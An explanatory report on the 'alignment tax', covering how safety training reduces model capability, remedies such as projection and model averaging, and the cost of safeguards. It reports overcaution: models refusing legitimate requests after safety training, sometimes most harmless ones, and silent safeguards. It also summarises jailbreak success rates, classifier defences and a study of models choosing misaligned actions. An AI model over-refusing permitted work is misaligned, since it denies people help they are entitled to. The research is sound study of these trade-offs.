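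The fullest set of tests used a model called s1.1-32B. Before safety training, it averaged 63.4% on the three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Training with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the reasoning average fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the Qwen assistant scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain cut harmful answers only to 30.8%, but the reasoning average fell less, to 56.3%.

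With DirectRefusal, the MATH500 score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% and the AIME24 score from 40% to 13.3%. In Leike's terms, a model that solves each competition problem with a probability of 13.3% needs four attempts per problem to reach 40%, which is a tax of 300%. That is probably an underestimate, because it assumes the model could solve every problem with enough attempts.

For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report only the science test, GPQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers on that test and the percentage of harmful answers.

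| Model | Right: before | Right: DirectRefusal | Right: SafeChain | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

The Qwen assistant gets 40.4% on the same test, so DirectRefusal erased each model's entire gain from reasoning training. SafeChain's results vary much more. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost one percentage point, which is about two questions and could easily be chance. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and became no safer, which is hard to describe as a trade-off.

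Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a closely related DeepSeek model had written its examples. Bai and colleagues' remark about their large models reflects the same idea, that safety training may do less harm when the examples resemble what the model would write anyway. Both are guesses made after the fact, so the evidence is thin, but the idea would explain why DirectRefusal did so much damage. A model that has learned to reason for pages is trained on 1,000 examples with only a sentence or two of reasoning, and it may carry that habit over to mathematics.

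If so, much of the loss comes from the style of the examples rather than their safety content. One could check this by training the same models on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short answers and seeing whether their mathematics scores fall as far. The published comparisons don't include this control.

There are also reasons to doubt the safety figures. DirectRefusal's questions come from the same collection as the test questions, which gives it an advantage over SafeChain. The collection's definition of harm is also broad. One of the harmful questions in the paper asks for "the f word" in Spanish, which the original s1.1 model answered correctly after several hundred words of reasoning. A model that refuses to answer looks safer by this measure, but a translator might call it an over-refusal. Huang and colleagues measured only reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, so a model that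 had started to refuse ordinary questions would not have scored worse on safety.

They conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this way of training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, saying in its definition of the safety tax that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. The definition assumes an answer that should come from experiments, and Bai and colleagues' larger models are a counterexample. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more sensibly recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that one has to fall when another rises.

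### Are more capable models less safe?

Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning training made models less safe. The Qwen assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions. After reasoning training, the figure was between 29.5% and 60.4%, and the best reasoner of the three models had the highest rate. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other experiments with the same result, including some on models that handle images. Part of the capability loss attributed to safety training may therefore come from repairing damage that an earlier stage of training did to the model's safety.

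In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) instead compared how well finished models resisted attempts to get harmful answers. They tested 32 open models from thirteen families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking from Alibaba, were all reasoning models. Li and colleagues think reasoning helps because it lets a model reconsider a harmful answer before finishing it. Size mattered less than reasoning ability and training, and the smaller GPT-OSS model came first.

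Some of the least safe models were also reasoning models. DeepSeek had made several small reasoning models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's output. These were consistently less safe than the models they started from, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' figures for one of them. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to treat safety as a goal throughout post-training, because training for capability alone can make a model less safe.

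This is good evidence that one model can be both capable and safe. It is weaker evidence about the tax, because nobody outside OpenAI has a version of GPT-OSS that went through the same training without the safety work, and that version might reason even better. Li and colleagues also suggest that the gaps between families may reflect how much each company invests in safety research. A rich company can afford to invest more in both capability and safety, so its models would do well on both even if each gain in safety had reduced their capability somewhat.

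*Alignment Pretraining*, a January 2026 study with a proper baseline, reports that adding alignment material to the pre-training text appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The loss is far smaller than with DirectRefusal, although the two methods aim at different kinds of safety.

*EvalSafetyGap* describes a hypothesis that would explain why the capability loss can be so small. Some post-training may change a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning. Studies of particular models fit this hypothesis, including some that trace refusals to a few components inside the network. But if refusal is that separate from the rest of the model, a low tax may also mean that refusal is easy to remove.

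### Refusals of legitimate requests

For customers of commercial models, refusals are probably a more familiar drawback of alignment than lower mathematics scores. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early, at a stage when many of their models told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever the users expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blamed their models' excessive refusals on the way they had collected their data. When contractors tried to provoke harmful behaviour, they picked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but never saw a really good reply to a difficult request. Refusing is also easier to learn than answering helpfully, because a model only has to recognise that a request is sensitive. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

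Developers now report on over-refusal in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on questions about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model refuses malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. The extra refusals of legitimate requests are a performance tax that the usual coding tests wouldn't detect.

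With Fable 5, most of the capability loss comes from filters that pass certain requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports higher figures from outside testers. In Artificial Analysis's composite of ten tests of economically useful work, the weaker model handled about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

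These figures are consistent. Most people rarely ask about viruses or software vulnerabilities, so the average is low, but a biologist may lose access to the stronger model for most of a working day. An average over all users doesn't show this, just as an average over many tests can hide a large loss in one subject.

The size of the tax also depends on how the tester scores requests that went to the weaker model. Suppose this happens on 8% of tasks, and that Fable 5 would have got 70% of those right while the weaker model, Opus 4.8, gets 60%. If the tester accepts the weaker model's answers, the overall score falls by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points. If the tester counts them as failures, it falls by 0.08 × 70 = 5.6 points. Artificial Analysis accepted the answers, and Vals AI published scores for both methods. Accepting the answers is closer to what a customer experiences, because the customer gets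 an answer, while counting them as failures is a better measure of what Fable 5 itself will do.

Anthropic says in the card for Fable 5.1 that the model's filters wrongly flag fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. They still intervene more often than those of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 is more capable in that area. A more capable model can therefore have a higher tax of this kind, even if alignment training doesn't lower its scores on ordinary tests.

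OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can become more cautious with users the company flagged as potentially high-risk. A single over-refusal rate for such a model would mean little, because two users could get different answers to the same request.

Safeguards can also make a model less useful by making users distrust its answers. Fable 5 has safeguards against some work on developing AI models. Unlike its biology and cybersecurity filters, these don't tell users when they step in, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, an essay on the website LessWrong, accepts that the AI-development safeguards affect only 0.03% of queries. It argues that they can do more harm than that figure suggests, because anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may now wonder whether the model held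 back on purpose. No benchmark measures this loss of trust, which could drive away customers whose queries the safeguards never affected.

### From small open models to commercial ones

Much of the evidence for a large performance tax comes from open models, because outsiders can retrain them and compare the results, but those models may be too small to represent larger ones. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Consistent with that warning, when they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training the networks that score answers, the smallest network became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the largest became 1.5% less accurate.

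Model size alone can't explain why some models lose capability and others gain it. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiment had 32 billion parameters, well above the 13 billion at which Bai and colleagues found gains. The InstructGPT model that lost 13 points in translation before the repair had 175 billion. The content of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as size.

Larger models are not necessarily easier to make safe in every respect. Canale measured how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target rises with a model's size, in small classifiers and in open models with up to 72 billion parameters. A classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much computing power to get the success rate of attacks below 10% (the computing power grew as size to the power 0.60). The effort needed to correct false answers barely changed with size. The effort needed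 to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose almost in proportion to size, but the result was too uncertain to classify. Canale measured training effort, not lost capability, and makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

Canale also proves that extrapolating from small models can underestimate the effort needed to make larger ones safe. Suppose one safety problem takes 99 units of effort in a small model and grows with the square root of size, while another takes 1 unit and grows as size to the power 1.5. In the small model, the second problem is 1% of the total and easy to overlook. In a model 100 times larger, the first takes 990 units and the second takes 1,000. This assumes that the two amounts of effort add up and that each keeps growing at the same rate, which may not be true of real systems. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that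 small models will always overstate the tax because they did in 2022.

The training differs even more than the models do. DirectRefusal consists of 1,000 refusals, and training on it took about ten minutes on eight chips. Commercial developers train for safety alongside many other goals. Huang and colleagues quote DeepSeek's description of its final training stage, which aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. A company that saw its model's mathematics score fall by half would presumably change the training before release. So the 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is best read as a warning about one crude method, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate what customers of commercial models lose.

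Commercial models probably lose much less capability on ordinary tasks, and they almost certainly do better than a raw base model. The loss is hard to measure because the right comparison is with an equally well-trained assistant that had no safety training, and companies don't sell one. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 when no filter is triggered, but both models have had alignment training. Outsiders couldn't check that claim at launch because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public.

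## Whether the loss of capability can be avoided

Safety training can damage unrelated skills because a neural network uses the same parameters, called weights, to translate French, do arithmetic and refuse requests. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error reflects only how the model answers harmful requests, a step that improves those answers may also make the model worse at French, and nothing in the calculation prevents this.

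Researchers call this loss of capability catastrophic forgetting. It happens when a network learns several things in turn, because the earlier examples are no longer there to correct the damage. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes chatbot training this way because each stage after pre-training changes both the data and the goal. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. As the model's reward score rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. If they had stopped training early, they would have found a gain in common-sense reasoning and losses in the other two abilities.

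Besides overwriting, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* mentions badly chosen training data and poorly adjusted refusals as possible causes of the lost capability. A remedy for forgetting won't necessarily help with those.

### A geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to work out mathematically when the loss is avoidable. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, so that moving the point that way makes the model's behaviour safer. Each capability also has its own direction, the one in which a small move improves it fastest.

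Alignment training moves the model's representations, and a limit B caps how far. The limit stands for the penalty that RLHF usually includes for drifting too far from the original model. The safety gain, ΔS, is the distance moved along the safety direction, and the change in capability, ΔC, is the distance moved along the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

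ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose B is 1 and the angle between the safety and capability directions is 120 degrees, so the two partly oppose each other. Moving straight along the safety direction gives the largest possible safety gain, 1, but reduces capability by 0.5. A developer who refuses to lose any capability can still gain 0.87 in safety, so the entire capability loss comes from pursuing the last 0.13. A developer who accepts a capability loss of 0.1 gains 0.91.

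If the angle is 60 degrees instead, the largest safety gain is still 1, but achieving it also raises capability by 0.5. A developer can therefore make the model safer without losing capability. A developer who wants to raise capability by more than 0.5 still faces a trade-off, because raising it by the maximum of 1 reduces the safety gain to 0.5.

| Angle | Change in capability at the largest safety gain | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Young's tax rate |
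|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows a problem with the paper's wording. Young defines the tax rate τ for a single capability as cos² α. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, although safety training helps capability at 60 degrees and harms it at 120. Young says that when τ is 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability, and calls the trade-off at 0 degrees "linear and unavoidable". But at 0 degrees the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability, and the unavoidable conflict is instead at 180 degrees.

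The tax rate correctly measures how much safety a developer gives up by holding capability exactly constant, since the remaining safety gain is B√(1 − τ). But predicting whether a capability will improve or worsen requires the cosine itself, and Young's own result about negative taxes depends on the cosine's sign.

Young also predicts that the part of the tax caused by overlap between unrelated features will shrink as models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some unrelated features have to overlap. If features are arranged at random, each unrelated capability adds 1/d to the tax rate on average, where d is the number of dimensions. A hundred such capabilities would add 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000.

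The other part of the tax doesn't shrink as models grow, because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and feelings as manipulative writing. If the two are the same skill, a bigger model won't separate them. Young suggests measuring the tax on each task in models of different sizes to see whether it falls or levels off. The test should record whether each effect is a loss or a gain, because squaring the tax removes its sign, and a squared tax that levels off could also be a lasting benefit.

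The theory also covers conflicts between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Young concludes that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between them. Suppose the two goals are at right angles, and the direction of better reasoning is at 60 degrees to one and 120 degrees to the other. Without any restriction, a developer can gain 0.71 on both goals at once. Holding reasoning fixed lowers the most that each goal could gain on its own from 1 to 0.87, but the developer can still gain 0.71 on both. Young counts this as an improvement because 0.71 is now 82% of the maximum for each goal instead of 71%. But the model is no safer than it would be without the restriction, since a restriction can't make possible any gain that was impossible without it.

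Young ran no experiments, but shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, while conceding that they would fit any theory that allows degrees between conflict and independence. The theory assumes that training changes the model only slightly and that someone has already chosen the right safety direction. The results describe average behaviour, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against deliberate attacks.

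The assumption that safety is a straight line in the model's representations has mixed support. Researchers have traced refusals to particular components in some models, but *EvalSafetyGap* points out that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a separate filter. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for separate safety directions in models' weights and internal activity, and concluded that safety subspaces are not linearly distinct. This result doesn't refute Young's formula, which allows safety and capability to overlap, but it makes it less likely that developers can simply train for safety in a direction at right angles to everything else.

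### Rehearsing old skills and averaging models

The most obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep training the model on pre-training text during RLHF, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This is difficult because pre-training covers so much. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as RLHF data, and estimate that this was still only about 0.01% of the original text.

Developers can also mix ordinary requests or problems into safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* added 10,000 general examples to its 10,000 safety examples, which lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. *SAVeR²*, which trains reasoning models by rewarding good answers, mixes in mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. Without them, the model's score fell by 2.5 points on a mathematics test and 3.6 points on a programming test.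 Its score on a test of whether both its reasoning and its answers are safe fell by 16 points, though two other safety scores barely changed.

Model averaging needs no pre-training data. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RLHF and averages its weights with those of the finished model. If a weight was 3.0 before RLHF and 4.0 afterwards, an average that counts the finished model for one fifth gives 3.2. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping training early, penalising large weight changes and several other methods, and found that it gave a better combination of reward and retained skill than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying pre-training text on two of three benchmarks.

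They then divided the network into three blocks of layers. Averaging only the first block improved both the reward and the scores on language tests, possibly because the early layers handle basic features of words that every task needs. Their final method therefore sets a separate averaging ratio for each block. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of Zephyr's answers that GPT-4 rated above its own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, and Lin and colleagues say that the tax "has not been fully eliminated".

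In Young's theory, plain averaging is a rather inefficient remedy. If the safety and capability directions are 120 degrees apart, going halfway back to the original model reduces the capability loss from 0.5 to 0.25 but halves the safety gain to 0.5. A better choice of direction would have given a safety gain of 0.87 with no capability loss. It is harder to explain with this theory how averaging could improve both safety and capability, unless RLHF had made some layers worse at everything.

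### Removing the part of an update that does damage

Developers can try to find that better direction with a method called projection. They first use a small sample of ordinary tasks to work out which directions matter for capability. At each step of safety training, the software then subtracts the part of the update that lies along those directions. In the 120-degree example, this removes the movement that would have reduced capability by 0.5 and keeps the rest of the update.

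*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with 100 to 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers. After two rounds of safety training without projection, the open assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 64.3 to 51.9 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. With projection, it finished at 64.0 and resisted harmful requests about as well. Projection worked less well on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whose IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 without it and to 57.7 with it. Projection also didn't make the safety training easier to defeat. After one round of training on Qwen, an automated attack succeeded 26% of the time with projection and 32% without it.

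Most of the paper's headline improvement comes from one test. The paper reports that projection raised Qwen's "average gain" over ten tests from 34.0% to 42.7%. This average is the mean percentage change from the original score, so small changes on tests with low original scores affect it heavily. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, Qwen originally scored 3.3%. Safety training reduced that to 0.5%, while projection kept it at 3.0%. This 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 points of the increase in the average.

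Projection protects only the skills in the sample. When the researchers used only examples of helpful answers, Qwen's SimpleQA score after one round of training was 1.9%, compared with 3.2% when they used only examples of truthful answers. The important directions also change during training. When the researchers calculated them only once, the score was 1.5%, no better than without projection.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter rule. They run 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They then allow only weight changes that leave each layer's output for these inputs almost unchanged. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of harmful requests from one test collection fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Most capability scores changed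 by less than a point, and the largest loss was 2.9 points, in instruction-following.

When Niu and colleagues increased the sample used for this protection from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their capability but became less safe. We would expect this from Young's formula, because each extra direction a developer protects leaves less room for safety.

Both methods remove the overlap between safety and capability even where it helps. At 60 degrees, they would discard a capability gain of 0.5. *SAVeR²* avoids this by removing the conflicting part of a safety update only if the update would reduce reasoning performance. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, this prevents any loss of reasoning performance. Smaller errors can still build up over many steps, and larger steps make them worse.

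With a DeepSeek reasoning model of 7 billion parameters, the *SAVeR²* method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while average capability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The whole loss came from one programming test, LiveCodeBench, where the score fell by 6 points. Scores on the other tests stayed level or rose. Projection was only partly responsible for preserving capability. Without it, the model solved about 12 fewer of the 500 problems on the mathematics test and scored 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The careful choice of rewards and training problems presumably explains much of the remaining effect.

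### Writing safety examples in the model's own style

Projection changes how a model learns from safety examples, but a developer can also change the examples themselves. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests Huang and colleagues' guess that examples close to the model's own writing do less harm to its capabilities.

In this method, the model restates each safety example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. A filter rejects restatements that are longer than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or that comment on the task instead of doing it, and replaces them with the original text. The researchers then train the model on the resulting examples in the usual way.

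They tried this on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training, with three sets of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Reasoning: original wording | Reasoning: model's own wording | Safety: original wording | Safety: model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

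Rewording the examples recovered most of the loss with DirectRefusal but very little with STAR-1, and the model still lost at least 9 points in every case. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal examples and to 60.1% with the reworded ones. However, the reworded examples left that version noticeably weaker against disguised harmful requests.

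In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many they reworded. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none reworded to 66.4% with all of them reworded. This is good evidence that the wording of the examples causes much of the loss. It doesn't show which aspect of the wording matters, because DirectRefusal's reasoning is very short and the model's own version may simply be longer. The results may also vary a good deal between training runs, since accuracy was 16.4% in a separate experiment that seems to have used the same 600-example set.

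The paper's best result came from combining rewording with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The model's average reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. The combination therefore avoided the loss of reasoning for at least one small model on one group of tests.

Developers may also need far fewer safety examples than they use. After training on ten examples from STAR-1, s1.1-7B had a safety score of 98.2%, about the same as after training on a thousand. But it refused about 70% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, all of which the original model had answered. The ten examples were probably all refusals, like those in the R1-ACT sample, so the model had little chance to learn when not to refuse.

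### Adding well-behaved AI to the pre-training text

These remedies all try to protect a finished model from later training. *Alignment Pretraining* instead changes the text a model is trained on from the start. It trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The documents look like news articles, research papers, stories and other kinds of writing.

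They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time. The researchers had written those documents around the same scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios with no matching documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped much less. After the same post-training, and when asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the extra documents did so 9% of the time.

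When the documents were included throughout training, the average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Adding them only near the end was nearly as effective and reduced the average only to 47%. The paper calls this a "minimal" tax, which is fair for the average but less so for some of the tests. With the documents included throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on simple science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. With the documents added late, the largest loss was on general knowledge, from 53% to 47%, while arithmetic improved slightly. Each version took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much of the change was due to chance.

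Choosing between two written options is also very different from behaving well over a complicated task. These documents are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or seeking power, while DirectRefusal is meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A developer would probably want both, and would have to add the two losses together.

### What remains, and whether a remedy works elsewhere

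A model that keeps its reasoning ability after safety training may still refuse too many harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²* wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. The researchers then added harmless requests that look dangerous, and rewarded the model for recognising and answering them. This reduced wrong refusals to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate, and the average safety score fell by about 3 points. The paper says the method "effectively" eliminates the tax, but it defines the tax as lost reasoning, which does not include wrong refusals.

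A remedy may also work less well on other tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compared several remedies on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after one round of safety training. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures instruction-following, and MMLU measures general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
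|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety examples only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| With model averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| With general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 71.5 |
| With projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

Averaging recovered more than half of the lost instruction-following ability but removed about half of the safety gain. The general examples, which were meant to protect capability, made the model less safe and worse on both capability tests. Projection did best overall, but the people who introduced it also ran this comparison and chose the tests. They also tried STAIR, an existing safety method, which reduced the IFEval score to 27.0.

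LoRA's record is especially uneven. Young cites work by Mou and colleagues in which it kept capability within 1% of the original. It also performed very well with the reworded safety examples. Yet *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8 when both rounds of safety training used LoRA.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of test. Niu and colleagues tried a rival method called W-DOOR on two assistants of similar size, Llama and Qwen. On a test of school mathematics, Llama fell from 75.4% to 71.1%, while Qwen fell from 81.7% to 57.9%. Another method, which used only labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, hurt Llama more, lowering its score by 13 points and Qwen's by 1.

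The effect of training on the same safety examples, STAR-1, also varied widely between two studies. In *SAVeR²*, it reduced a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on a test of 500 mathematics problems from 92.8% to 90.4%. In the rewording study, it reduced s1.1-7B's score on the same test from 81.4% to 54.3%. The two models are the same size, but they had learned to reason in different ways, and the researchers used different training settings.

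Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, which *SAVeR²* trained on 1,024 chips. Its score for safe reasoning on harmful requests rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The paper's main comparison for that model includes no tests of mathematics or programming, where smaller reasoning models had lost the most.

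## How much money, computing power and time alignment takes

Even a method that preserves all of a model's capabilities takes time and money to apply. Mixing general examples into safety training, for instance, lengthened one small experiment from under two hours to over four. Commercial developers also pay staff and raters, test each model, and run safeguards for as long as they sell it. No AI company seems to have published the full cost of aligning a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from scattered figures.

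### Adding up the bill for one model

Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a model and $3 billion on the inference compute to serve customers for a year. The costs in this table are invented, but the last column describes what real companies have made public.

| Item | Invented cost | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: 200 people for six months, at $1 million a year each | $100 million | Rough headcounts, no known payroll |
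| Human raters: 500,000 comparisons at $20 each | $10 million | Very few since InstructGPT |
| Computing power for alignment training | $40 million | One company's share for all safety work, none known for a single model |
| Evaluation and outside testing | $25 million | Some hours of testing, no known prices |
| Ethical review | $5 million | None known |
| Safeguards on each request: 1% of inference compute | $30 million | Percentages from two companies |
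| **Total** | **$210 million** | |

The first five items add up to $180 million, or 9% of the development cost, and would cost about the same if the model had half as many customers. The company pays for the safeguards on every request, so their cost grows with sales. If the safeguards added 23.7% to the inference compute, as one version of Anthropic's did in 2025, they would cost $711 million, nearly four times as much as the first five items combined.

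Human raters are hard to count because most work for contractors. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 open jobs in human data at xAI, which seems to keep this work in-house. The other leading companies also rely on human raters but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly.

Companies sometimes report the hours spent on outside testing but not the price. In Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost only about $500,000. The UK's AI Security Institute also did some testing, presumably at taxpayers' expense.

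Ethical review may be the hardest item to price. Outsiders can see that Anthropic decided to sell Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few customers, but not how many people worked on the decision or for how long. Much of the work probably consists of meetings between managers, lawyers and researchers whose pay comes from other budgets.

The cost of the next model depends on how much of this work the company can reuse. If it can reuse half, the cost before release falls from $180 million to $90 million. Each model's reported cost also depends on how the company divides shared costs. A $50 million research project that produces a method for five models adds $10 million to each if split evenly, but charging it all to the first overstates that model's cost and understates the cost of the next four.

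### Early estimates of cost and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He counted the software for RLHF, the raters and their managers, computing power, and researchers' time. He left out the cost of the wider alignment research community. He argued that if someone found a method that worked for models of any ability, the search for it would be a one-time cost of advanced AI, and it would make no sense to count it as a cost of the models of 2022.

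The percentage is now mainly of historical interest. According to Leike, most of the cost was fixed, so its share of the total should shrink as models get more expensive. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But companies also do far more alignment work than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and without their financial accounts it's hard to tell whether alignment spending has grown faster than total spending.

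Leike also said that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that by late 2022 his team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. The work is slow because the steps of RLHF come one after another, and most need some debugging.

He warned against extrapolating from this improvement, because at some point models will do work that people struggle to judge, and developers will need new training methods in which AI helps with the evaluation. A team that has cut its old process to three months may then have to start again with a slow new one. Nobody seems to have published a comparable pair of figures for a 2026 model.

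Delay could easily be the largest cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, a company of that size would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue from a three-month delay, eight times the whole invented bill. This overstates the loss, since only part of the revenue is profit and some customers would buy later. Still, a company that wants a lower alignment tax may do better to hire more people and finish sooner than to save on salaries.

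### Safeguards on each request

The best public figures are for Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calls the compute overhead of the first prototype high and that of an updated version moderate. Anthropic says the updated version increased compute costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. It puts the extra compute cost of the 2026 version at about 1%.

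The 2025 version, with its 23.7% overhead, cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers) from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised chip for running language models. Anthropic says the 2026 version is even more robust, so the company doesn't seem to have saved money by accepting less safety.

The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic estimated the overhead. The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 requests and answers from Claude's real traffic and found the average length of the requests and of the answers. They used these averages to calculate how many tokens the classifiers would have to read and write.

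To see how such a calculation works, suppose a request has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 500. At Fable 5's prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the exchange costs 3.5 cents. A classifier that reads all 1,500 tokens at $1 per million costs 0.15 cents, an overhead of about 4%. If the main model were ten times cheaper, the same classifier would add 43%. (Prices aren't the same as computing costs, but the proportions work in the same way.)

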